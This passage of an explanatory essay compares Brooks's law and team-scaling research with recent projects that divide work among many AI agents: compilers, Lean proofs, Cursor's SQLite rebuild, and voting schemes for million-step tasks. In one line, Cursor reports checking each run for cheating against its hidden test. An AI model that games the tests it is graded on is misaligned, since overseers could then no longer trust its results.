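| Scholtes's method without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The results depended more on the method than on which projects were studied. Even after both corrections, one method shows gains in 85% of all the projects and the other in 37%, so these two studies can't settle the question.

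*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev, Scholtes et al., 2022) covers 201 projects, chosen to span team sizes from 2 to 1,711. Among teams whose members worked with similar numbers of colleagues and edited similar shares of each other's code, doubling the team reduced output per member by 22 to 30%, depending on the measure of output. Total output would therefore rise by 40 to 56%, which means a parallel exponent (the power of team size to which output is proportional) of about 0.5 to 0.6. People also produced much less when they spent more of their time changing code that others had written.

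This is probably the best of the three estimates, because the researchers deliberately sampled both small and large teams, removed duplicate accounts and left out unusually large uploads. But team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in output per member. All three studies measure the amount of code or the number of changes, not the quality of the software, so a team that writes twice as much code to do the same job would look twice as productive.

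None of this tests Brooks's law directly. The law says that adding people to a late project makes it later, which requires the newcomers to delay the work more than they advance it. In Gote and colleagues' data, larger teams produce more in total but less per person.

### How much better the best programmers are

The number of average programmers needed to replace an expert depends on how much more the expert produces. Brooks relied on an experiment by Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1968) with a group of experienced programmers. The best were about ten times as productive as the worst and wrote programs that were about five times better on measures of speed and size. Performance did not correlate with experience, although Brooks doubted this was generally true.

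Such ratios compare the best programmer with the worst, though people often quote them as if they compared an expert with an average programmer. One very slow participant can therefore produce a huge ratio. If the best programmer outperforms the typical one by the same factor as the typical one outperforms the worst, a ratio of ten means that the best is √10, or about 3.2, times as productive as the typical one. The ratio also grows with the size of the group, because a larger group will usually include more extreme people.

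The experiment's ratios also mix differences between people with differences between their tools. The experiment was designed to compare working at a computer terminal with handing in programs and waiting for the results, and some participants used more convenient programming languages than others. In his 1999 reanalysis, *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading*, Lutz Prechelt rejected the experiment's most famous ratio, for debugging time, and recommended comparing groups of fast and slow programmers instead of the single fastest and slowest.

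Later research still suggests that skill matters a great deal. *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (Brooks, 1995) cites a cost model by Barry Boehm in which team quality affects a project four times as much as the next most important factor. Brooks also cites programming contests run by Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister, in which programmers from the same organisation performed similarly and the best performers overall had quieter, more private offices. Some apparent differences in individual talent may therefore be due to the workplace.

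Gote and colleagues' estimate of how output grows with team size can turn these ratios into a rough number of replacements. Matching the output of an expert who produces 3.2 times as much as an average programmer would take a team of 6 to 11, and matching one who produces ten times as much would take about 36 to 115. A team that does the same amount of work may still produce a worse design, as with the 150 programmers who wrote the OS/360 specifications.

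### Amdahl's law and Gunther's law

Computer designers have studied a similar problem, because a machine with many processors has to divide its work among them. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that N workers can speed up a job. If p is the share of the work that they can do in parallel, the limit is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

If 95% of the work can run in parallel, even infinitely many workers finish at most twenty times as fast as one, and if only half can, at most twice as fast. Brooks recommended spending a third of a software schedule on planning, a sixth on writing code and half on testing. On that schedule, a thousand copies that only write code could make the project at most 1.2 times as fast, even if they finished the code instantly.

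Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five AI agents. Each team had twenty programming tasks, which the researchers assigned to specific agents in advance. When 18 of the tasks were independent, the law's limit for five agents was about 3.6 times the speed of one. Teams did speed up, but overall they fell significantly short of the law's limits. When 16 of the tasks depended on each other, extra agents made almost no difference.

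Amdahl's law assumes that workers never get in each other's way, so in this formula an extra worker can't slow the job down. The performance analyst Neil Gunther added a term for the effort of keeping workers consistent with each other. In his universal scalability law, N workers produce

N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

times as much as one worker. The constant α measures how much they wait for something that only one can use at a time, such as a single reviewer. The constant β measures the cost of keeping every pair consistent, and N(N − 1) is twice Brooks's number of pairs. If β is zero, Gunther's formula is the same as Amdahl's, with α as the share of work that can't run in parallel.

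Output is highest when N is about √((1 − α)/β). The table uses α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, which are only illustrative.

| Workers | Output under Amdahl's law (α = 0.05) | Output under Gunther's law (β = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 0.95 |

In this example, output peaks at 31 workers, who produce about nine times as much as one. A hundred workers produce less than ten do, and 1,000 produce less than one. If communication took a hundredth of the effort, the peak would move to about 308 workers, but the highest output would only double, to about 18 times that of one worker. Most of the loss would then come from waiting, so the firm would do better to hire a second reviewer. The formula describes workers who share a job, so it doesn't apply in the same way to copies that make separate attempts without exchanging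 anything.

### Which of Brooks's causes apply to copies

*Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, a chapter of the 1995 edition, lists three ways that adding people increases the total effort: dividing the work again is disruptive, the new people need training, and there is more communication. The original book also discusses steps that must happen in order and the difficulty of keeping a design unified. Using copies of an AI agent instead of people changes some of these difficulties far more than others.

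Copying reduces training time more than it reduces the other work of adding people, because a manager can fork a copy that already knows the job. In Brooks's example of the late project, two newcomers who needed no training would let the team finish after 4.4 months instead of five, even if dividing the work again and extra testing took three person-months. But forked copies share only what the original knew when it was forked. If they change different parts of the program for a day, each will have outdated information about the rest.

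Dividing the work again also becomes easier in some ways, because copies can readily switch tasks and redo lost work. But someone still has to divide it into mostly independent parts, which requires understanding the whole product.

Copies can exchange messages quickly, but reading them takes time from each copy's own work, so it is better to need fewer messages. On OS/360, every programmer had the project's workbook, which grew to over 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that programmers should know only how to use each other's parts, not what is inside them. Brooks called this "a recipe for disaster" in 1975, but admitted in his 1995 chapter that Parnas had been right. The same principle suits copies of an agent, because each can then work from a short description of the parts around its own.

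Steps that depend on earlier ones limit how fast a project can finish, however many copies work on it. A faster model can shorten each step, but a second copy can't test a complete system until the first has put it together.

Merging the parts also remains a problem, because two parts can each pass their own tests and still fail together. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that agents left to choose their own tasks overwrote each other's files. Brooks estimated that a repair has a 20 to 50% chance of causing a new fault, so removing one fault and all those that follow from it takes 1.25 to 2 repairs on average. More copies can make the repairs sooner, but if they all change the same code at once, they may create faults that none of them would have created alone.

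Whether copies would produce conflicting designs is harder to judge. Copies of one model have similar habits, so they may well choose the same names and conventions where people would argue. But they also make random choices and see different parts of the project, so two copies could still design reasonable but incompatible ways to store a patient's appointments. If a single copy made all the design decisions, the design would be unified but only as good as a mediocre designer could make it. The hospital could instead make its engineer the surgeon and use copies as the copilot, tester, toolsmith and clerk. That would avoid the cost of a large support staff, but the hospital would still need the engineer.

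## Dividing a project among AI agents

In the past year, several companies have divided large projects among teams of AI agents, sometimes with hardly any human direction. In many of these teams, a planner agent splits up the job and assigns the parts, and each worker agent carries out one part.

The largest projects used some of the strongest models of their time, so they show what strong agents can achieve by dividing the work, but not what mediocre ones could.

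### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates code that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted this one to compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

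The team had no planner. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and usually picked the most obvious next problem. To claim a task, it added a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system (software that records and merges changes to shared code) forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and removed its claim. A fresh copy then took its place and learned about the project from notes that earlier copies had left.

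Dividing the work among agents worked well while the compiler they were building was failing many separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get it to compile a different open-source program.

Compiling the kernel was harder to divide among the agents because it is a conjunctive task, in which one badly compiled file can stop the whole kernel from working. All the agents hit the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes, so having 16 of them didn't help.

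Carlini divided the work again using GCC, an established C compiler. A script chose most of the kernel's files at random and compiled them with GCC, then compiled the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share of the files correctly. If not, the script moved some of those files to GCC and tried again. If the agents' compiler fails on one file in 1,000 and each trial rules out half of the remaining files, about ten trials will find it. Because the selections were random, the agents found different faults in different files and could work at the same time. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so Carlini needed another method to find those.

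The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build the kernel for three families of processors. Carlini says the cost was a fraction of what it would have been to write the compiler personally. But the $20,000 doesn't include Carlini's time, most of which went into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment.

The compiler falls short of expert work in several ways. The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with all optimisations turned off, and its own source code is well below what an expert might write. On one family of processors, it relies on GCC to compile the code for an early stage of starting Linux, because the agents' version took up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations, but new features and fixes often broke something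 that already worked. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner also thought that design matters more now that AI can automate implementation.

The quality of the model also mattered. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, including Opus 4.5, whose compiler passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Carlini doesn't report trying to make up the difference with more copies of Opus 4.5.

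### Two formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Formalising a proof means writing out every step, including those mathematicians normally skip, in a language that a computer can check. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community project to formalise a proof of the theorem in 2024, and people expected it to take years.

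In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents finished a formal proof in 11 days. They ran on an Anthropic research model roughly as capable as Claude Fable 5.1 and wrote the proof in the language Lean. Their first attempts had failed. The agents had lost track of which results depended on which and had duplicated work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026), a page by DAPLab, the Columbia University lab behind the platform they later used.

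The platform, Prove2Me, stored the project as a graph in which each statement pointed to the smaller statements that its proof needed. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones or look up which statements were ready to work on. Each statement had its own file, separate from its proof, so agents rarely needed to edit the same file.

Writing the statements first also shortens the chain of steps that have to wait for each other. If theorem A depends on theorem B, one agent can prove B while another uses B to prove A, because the second agent needs only B's exact statement. Parnas recommended the same principle to programmers. This approach can waste a lot of work if B is false, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that these checks caught several false statements early.

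The agents were not as good at estimating how long each part would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major part of the proof, but they finished it that evening. One agent had labelled another result as a few days' work, although its proof needed a theorem that was expected to take months. These mistakes probably did little harm, because any free agent could take whatever part was ready next.

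People wrote no mathematics for the project except the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, occasionally suggested priorities. But the agents had a detailed route to follow, which Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, identifies as Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account of Wiles's argument. The agents also adapted 106 files from earlier formalisation projects. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and has about 13 million lines.

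Anthropic repeated the task with a larger team a few months later. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that model produced a proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing them. A lead agent was instructed to split up the problem and assign the parts to the other 999. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They submitted their proofs to a shared collection of files, where an automatic grader checked them.

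Each agent needed its own virtual machine. Earlier, when Anthropic ran teams on one shared machine, the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power at about 100 agents, and more than half of the runs of that size had to stop or restart.

The second team was about nine times as fast as the first, used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof a seventh as long. The larger number of agents doesn't account for all of this difference, because the second team also had a newer model and a head start. It began with the necessary definitions, 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved, and a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way). Choosing good milestones is a large part of planning such a proof.

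The token counts also suggest that the extra agents were far from fully used. The first team wrote about 6 billion output tokens in 11 days, or 23 million an hour. The second team was at least ten times as large but wrote only three times as much per hour, about 2 billion tokens in 28.7 hours, or 70 million an hour. Many agents may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean to check a proof or for another agent to finish.

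Both teams finished work in days that human experts had expected to take years. But they used models that were already very good at writing Lean, so neither run shows whether thousands of weaker agents could have finished at all.

### Cursor's web browser and database

Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, has published the most detailed comparison of ways to organise a large team of agents. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that for its first big project, hundreds of agents running GPT-5.2 worked on a web browser for a week in January without human help. The agents, divided into planners, workers and judges, produced millions of lines of code. Cursor's chief executive said the browser "kind of works", and one of its engineers said he wouldn't yet delete Chrome for it. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper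 models can handle most coding*, the system also had an integrator to resolve conflicts between agents, but it caused more delays than it prevented.

Cursor then redesigned the system and tried a job that the old version had struggled with. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how both versions of the system had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the internet or to SQLite's code and tests. Cursor graded the results with millions of database queries with known answers, and didn't tell the agents about this test.

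In the new system, planners, who never write code, split the goal into parts, which other planners can split again. Workers carry out the smallest parts and do no planning. Lin suspects that this division helps mainly by reducing how much each agent has to remember, and less by letting agents work in parallel. A single agent on a long job has to remember both the overall goal and the details of its current task, and tends to lose track of one or the other.

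Most of the other changes dealt with conflicts between agents. In the old system, two planners sometimes built the same thing in different ways without knowing about each other. Cursor now tells planners to make the design decisions themselves and never to leave the same decision to two branches of the project. Other planners knew about each other and kept reversing each other's changes. Planners now record decisions in shared documents, and the code that depends on a decision links to its document. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them, and the links show which code has to change.

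When two workers' edits conflicted, they usually either overwrote the other agent's change or gave up their own, so Cursor brought in a neutral agent to merge the two. Workers can also report a file that has grown too large, and the system then blocks changes to it until another agent has split it up. Agents tended to avoid changing central parts of the code even when they needed changing, so Cursor let them break other code as long as they left a comment explaining why. Agents whose work stopped compiling could then read the comment and adapt.

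Two further changes address the fact that copies share the same knowledge. Cursor used several reviewers that saw different things, such as the worker's whole record, only its output, or only the code, and some ran on different models. No reviewer caught everything, but together they caught more because their mistakes were less correlated. The agents also kept a short guide that every new copy read when it started. They used it to record surprises, which a new copy wouldn't know about.

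The table compares two runs that both used the model Grok 4.5.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Conflicts between changes | More than 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Main components of the program | 54, including three for the same job | 9 |

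The old team looked about seventy times as productive, but most of its changes were wasted. Cursor had to pause it within two hours, while the new team passed 80% of the test in four hours. Since both teams used the same model, the difference must come mostly from how the agents divided and combined their work. Lin doesn't report how much each change between the old and new teams contributed.

### Whether only the planner has to be strong

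Cursor tried four combinations of models with the new system. After four hours, they had passed between 73% and 85% of the test. All four eventually passed 100%, but at very different costs.

| Planner | Worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, and more than 90% in most. But in the cheapest run, the planner accounted for about two-thirds of the cost because its tokens were much more expensive. The workers in that run cost $411 in total, compared with $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run.

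Lin concludes that "few moments in a large task genuinely require frontier intelligence", such as dividing up the work at the start and making the main design decisions. After that, cheaper models only have to follow detailed instructions. If so, a firm could use one excellent planner and thousands of mediocre workers, an arrangement like Brooks's surgical team with the planner in place of the surgeon.

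The experiment doesn't test this claim properly, because no run had a weak planner. The most useful comparison would have been a run with Composer 2.5 in both roles. If that run had also passed the whole test, the strong planners would have been unnecessary. If it had failed, that would have been good evidence that planning is the part that needs a strong model. Lin writes that Cursor would like to run every combination.

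The Decoder reports that Composer 2.5, the cheaper worker, scores about as well on standard tests as GPT-5.5, the most expensive worker in the experiment. The runs therefore show that a cheap model can replace an expensive one of similar ability, which is much less surprising than mediocre workers replacing good ones.

The saving is hard to interpret. Most of the difference in total cost between the GPT-5.5 run and the cheapest run came from using fewer tokens. By The Decoder's figures, the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the cheapest run used 2.6 billion, while the average price per token across both roles was only about 30% lower in the cheapest run. The Decoder nevertheless attributes the gap between the two workers' bills almost entirely to prices.

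A better planner didn't reduce the cost of the workers. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so many fewer tokens that planning with it cost slightly less. However, the workers under Fable 5 used several times as many tokens as those under Opus 4.8 and cost more than $1,300. Cursor seems to have run each combination once, so these differences may be due to chance.

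The job also made planning easier than usual. An 835-page manual already specified what the database should do in most situations, and SQLite's code is public, so it was probably in the models' training data, though they couldn't access it during the runs. The test checks whether queries return the right answers, but not whether the database is fast or keeps its data when the power fails. Cursor looked for cheating after each run but writes that it hasn't done a deep manual analysis of the published code.

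Finally, Cursor has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Composer 2.5, and Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our" model because SpaceX recently bought Cursor's parent company. An outside group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it to choose a planner, though Cursor's interest is no reason to reject the figures.

An older experiment comes closer to pairing a strong planner with weaker workers. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team of agents that answers questions by searching the web. Claude Opus 4 led the team, and its helpers ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper and less capable model. On Anthropic's own set of research questions, the team scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. One question was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The lead could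 divide the companies among its helpers, while the single agent searched through them slowly and failed to find the answer.

Some of that gain came from doing more work. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On another test of finding information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. A single agent can't always use more tokens effectively, though, because it can only process a limited amount of text at once. In a team, each helper can read a lot and report only the important parts to the lead agent, so the team can cover more than the lead could alone.

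The lead's instructions also made a large difference. When it only told its helpers to research a shortage of computer chips, one investigated the car industry's problems in 2021 and two others ran the same searches on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic taught the lead to give each helper an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. Early versions started fifty helpers for simple questions, so Anthropic added rules for how many helpers to use for each kind of question.

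These results support part of Cursor's claim, because less capable helpers added a lot to a strong lead. Anthropic didn't report results for a team with a weaker lead, so the experiment doesn't show how good the lead has to be. Sonnet 4 was also a strong model at the time, and Anthropic found that switching to it from the previous version of Sonnet helped more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

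### Teams and single agents with the same number of steps

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a more controlled comparison. They tested nine models on six kinds of work, both as single agents and in four kinds of team with up to four agents. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. In centralised teams, a lead agent assigned work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the agents discussed the work with each other. Hybrid teams had a lead agent and some discussion. The maximum number of steps was the same for a whole team as for a single agent.

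The table shows how often a single agent succeeded and how much that rate rose or fell with a team. The changes are relative, so a rise from 40% to 60% counts as +50%.

| Work | One agent | Worst to best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks with many software tools | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
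| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software faults | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Centralised teams did best on financial analysis, succeeding 63.1% of the time. One agent could read a company's official filings while another followed regulatory news and a third looked at its operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and made little progress on any of them. This is the best evidence here on agents that are mediocre at a job, because the single agents failed two-thirds of the time. But the tasks were entry-level analyst work, and Kim and colleagues didn't compare the teams with human experts.

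The Minecraft tasks involved very little work that could be divided. To make a wall, an agent looks up the recipe, places the stones and crafts the item. One centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary because the recipe was available instantly and every agent could already see the inventory, so the team used up its budget on messages.

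The losses are partly due to the experiment's rules, which gave each agent in a team fewer steps than an agent working alone. That hurts on a task where one agent has to keep track of everything. Someone with the budget for more copies could give each one a full allowance of steps. The −70% also comes from the independent teams, which had no agent to compare answers or remove mistakes. However, the experiment limited steps, not tokens, and the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent.

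*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarised the first version of the study, which covered 180 combinations of model, team and task. The current version covers 260, because the researchers added the command-line tasks and the software faults. Teams gained almost nothing on either, although each combination covered only twenty tasks. Across all six kinds of work, the average effect of using a team is −0.3%, because the large gains and losses nearly cancel out.

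Kim and colleagues also propose that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This would favour teams of mediocre agents, which have more room to improve, but the rule fits the table poorly. Decentralised teams gained 6% on office tasks, where single agents already scored 62.9%, and hardly any team gained on the command-line tasks, where single agents scored 34.4%. The researchers calculated the threshold from two estimated effects, one of which could easily be zero. Whether the work divides naturally seems to be a better guide to whether a team will help than a single agent's success rate.

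It also matters who divides the project. In the twenty-task programming experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues, the typical team with assigned tasks was 1.36 times as fast as one agent, while the typical team that had to choose its own tasks was only 0.88 times as fast. The team that chose its own also failed 19 tests along the way, compared with four for the team with assigned tasks. Its agents overwrote each other's files and sometimes started a task before the parts it depended on existed.

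A disadvantage of assigning tasks in advance was that a slow agent held up the rest. Teams that chose their own tasks lost about half as much time to slow agents, because a faster agent could take over unfinished work. Carlini's agents and the first Fermat team had the advantages of both methods, because they chose their own tasks but had a system for claiming them or for seeing which were ready.

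### What made the work divisible

The large projects all had some way to separate the parts and check each one, but they didn't all have a planner.

| Project | Written guide | How agents stayed apart | Check on each part | Who split the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Rules of the C language, with GCC as a reference | A claim file for each task | Tests, and comparison with GCC | The agents, using Carlini's tests |
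| Fermat, 11 days | The 1995 account of the proof | A separate file for each statement | Lean | The agents, through the shared graph |
| Fermat, 28.7 hours | 60 statements and a one-sentence sketch | Claims in a shared database | Lean | One lead agent |
| SQLite | An 835-page manual | Separate branches of the plan | Compiler and AI reviewers | Planner agents |
| Web research | The user's question | Separate searches | The lead reads the findings | One lead agent |

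Giving agents separate files keeps them from overwriting each other's work, but it helps only if each part can also be tested separately. Carlini's agents had thousands of kernel files and still got stuck, because their only test was whether the whole kernel worked. Compiling the other files with GCC let them test some files at a time. Each agent could then tell whether its own repair had worked without waiting for the other 15 agents.

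A written specification also lets workers make compatible choices without asking each other. Without one, agents writing code in parallel make conflicting decisions about style and unusual cases, a problem that Yan, who works at the coding-agent company Cognition, raised in 2025 and explains in *Multi-Agents* (2026). In April 2026, Yan still saw little practical use of such teams. The arrangements that worked at Cognition let several agents contribute ideas but only one write at a time, which avoids the conflicts but gives up most of the speed.

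The projects that did succeed with many writers had unusually complete specifications, because somebody had already done the job once. C compilers, SQLite and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem all existed before the agents started. So did Bun, a tool for running programs. The Decoder reports that 64 copies of an early Fable 5 did most of the work of translating it from one programming language to another. The copies wrote more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. In each case, the agents did a huge amount of work but had little to decide about what the result should be.

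If nobody has written a specification, the planner has to write it, and any mistakes in it affect every worker. The planner might leave the same decision to two workers, as in Cursor's old system, or give vague instructions, as in Anthropic's early research teams. It might also split a job that one agent should do alone, as in the Minecraft tasks. A mediocre planner would probably make all three mistakes more often, although none of these experiments measured this.

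The hospital's plan to replace its booking software has some of the same advantages. The old software can act as a reference, so copies could send the same requests to both systems and investigate any differences. The staff could also swap in one new component at a time, much as Carlini mixed files from two compilers, so that they could trace a failure to that component. The engineer would have to list the cases where the old software is wrong, including the lost appointments, and describe anything new the hospital wants.

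Repairing the single fault in the old software is more like the work on the kernel before Carlini started using GCC. A thousand copies would all look for the same fault, and dividing the code among them would help little until somebody found a way to test one part at a time.

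## Cutting expert work into small steps

The agents that built the compiler and the database each worked on a part that still took many steps. Work can be divided further, so that each copy gets a single step, small enough that even a mediocre agent usually gets it right, and several copies attempt the same step. If this works, copies could do a long job as reliably as an expert, as long as someone can break it into such steps.

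### How errors compound

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake in 90% of attempts, a hundred steps in 37%, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. An expert who is right 99.99% of the time, less than one percentage point more often, completes the same 1,000 steps in 90% of attempts. These figures come from multiplying the success rates of the individual steps, as in Kremer's O-ring model, but over many more steps.

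The calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the job and that nobody corrects it. It also assumes that mistakes are random, and some evidence suggests that language models' mistakes often are. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models received an exact method for choosing each move. Their accuracy fell with the number of moves as it would if small random errors were accumulating, so they probably hadn't stopped understanding the method. Extra copies can help with such errors, because a second copy is unlikely to repeat a random mistake.

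### Von Neumann's unreliable parts

Early computers had a similar problem, because they contained thousands of vacuum tubes that sometimes failed. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from such parts. His basic idea was to feed the same data to several identical machines and accept the result that most of them give. If three machines err independently, each with probability η, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, which is about 0.03% for η = 1%.

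The part that counts the votes can also fail. If it does so with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³),

so voting can't make the result more reliable than the part that counts the votes. Von Neumann showed that repeated voting keeps errors at a low level only if ε is below 1/6. Above that, the output gradually becomes as uninformative as a coin toss. His construction for a complete machine needed much better parts, with an error rate below 0.73%.

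That construction also roughly tripled the number of parts for every extra step of serial depth, the longest chain of steps that each have to wait for the one before. At a depth of 160, it would multiply the number of parts by about 2 × 10^76. Von Neumann therefore proposed a second method, which carries each signal on a large bundle of wires and restores agreement within the bundle after every operation. With this method, a computer with 2,500 tubes that each fail 0.5% of the time could run for eight hours between errors, but it would need about 14,000 times as much equipment. Making the bundles 25% larger would make the computer about 1,600 times as reliable.

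Both methods need errors to stay independent. Von Neumann's design shuffles the wires between stages, because wires that come from the same part carry the same error. He also admitted that it was unrealistic to assume that every part has the same chance of failing regardless of its input. The assumption is also unrealistic for copies of an AI model, because some inputs mislead all of them.

### Voting until one answer leads by k

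Copies can use a more economical rule than a vote of fixed size. They attempt the same step until one answer has k more votes than any other, and the system accepts that answer. If there are only two possible answers and each vote is right with probability p, the accepted answer is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

To see why, take a sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k. If every right vote becomes wrong and every wrong vote becomes right, the wrong answer ends ahead by k. The original sequence has k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones than the flipped one, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, so it is also the overall odds that the right answer wins.

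At p = 99%, a single vote has odds of 99 to 1 of being right. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the odds to 9,801 to 1, so about one step in 10,000 goes wrong and the copies complete 1,000 steps about 90% of the time, the same as the expert. A lead of three raises the odds to 970,299 to 1, and the copies complete the job about 99.9% of the time. A lead of two takes slightly more than two votes per step on average, and a lead of three takes slightly more than three.

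Weaker agents need more votes. The table shows the smallest lead that gives at least a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps.

| Chance that one vote is right | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 5 | 6 |
| 80% | 7 | 12 |
| 60% | 23 | 115 |
| 51% | 229 | 11,450 |

As with an ordinary majority vote, extra votes make matters worse when a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

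### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests they cite, the best models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks and almost never with more.

Each copy made one move. It received the rules, a method for choosing the move, the previous move and the current position, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. The copies ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The system accepted an answer once it led by three votes.

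It also discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or was badly formatted, including any whose position didn't contain each of the twenty disks exactly once. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the copy misread the position and then repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space. Discarding such answers lowered the average error rate only slightly, because they were rare, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

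The system made every move correctly. A single copy with an error rate of one in 1,000 would have had practically no chance of doing the same. According to the formula, the chance would have been 35% with a lead of two and 99.9% with a lead of three.

The cost per step also grows slowly, because the lead needed rises only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost is roughly proportional to s × ln s. At p = 99%, going from 1,000 steps to a million raises the lead needed for 90% success from two to four, which doubles the cost per step. Giving each copy a longer stretch of work is much more expensive, because a vote is then correct only if the whole stretch is correct. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, with the same lead and the same accuracy per step, stretches of 100 steps cost about 2.7 times as much as single steps, and stretches of 1,000 cost about 23,000 times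 as much.

A less accurate model can be the better choice because extra votes from a cheap model cost so little. Among the commercial models tested, o3-mini made the fewest errors per step, but GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest expected cost for the whole job. Extra copies don't reduce the number of steps that must be done in order, however. If each step took five seconds, a million steps in a row would take about two months, even if all the votes on each step happened at the same time.

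### What the Hanoi result depends on

The copies didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle, because every prompt contained two rules that solve it: if the last move wasn't of the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A short computer program could follow these rules without any AI. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can think of one. If a hospital could write rules this exact for finding its booking fault, it would have little need for the engineer.

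In a smaller experiment, copies of the model also chose the steps. Some copies proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler tasks, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated until the pieces were easy enough to answer directly. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers correctly about 95% of the time. This is a start, but multiplication can be split up in well-known ways, which the model had very likely seen in training.

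Each Hanoi step is also self-contained, because a copy needs to know only the position and the last move. In a software project, the right change to one file may depend on a decision made three weeks earlier, so somebody has to include that decision in the copy's instructions.

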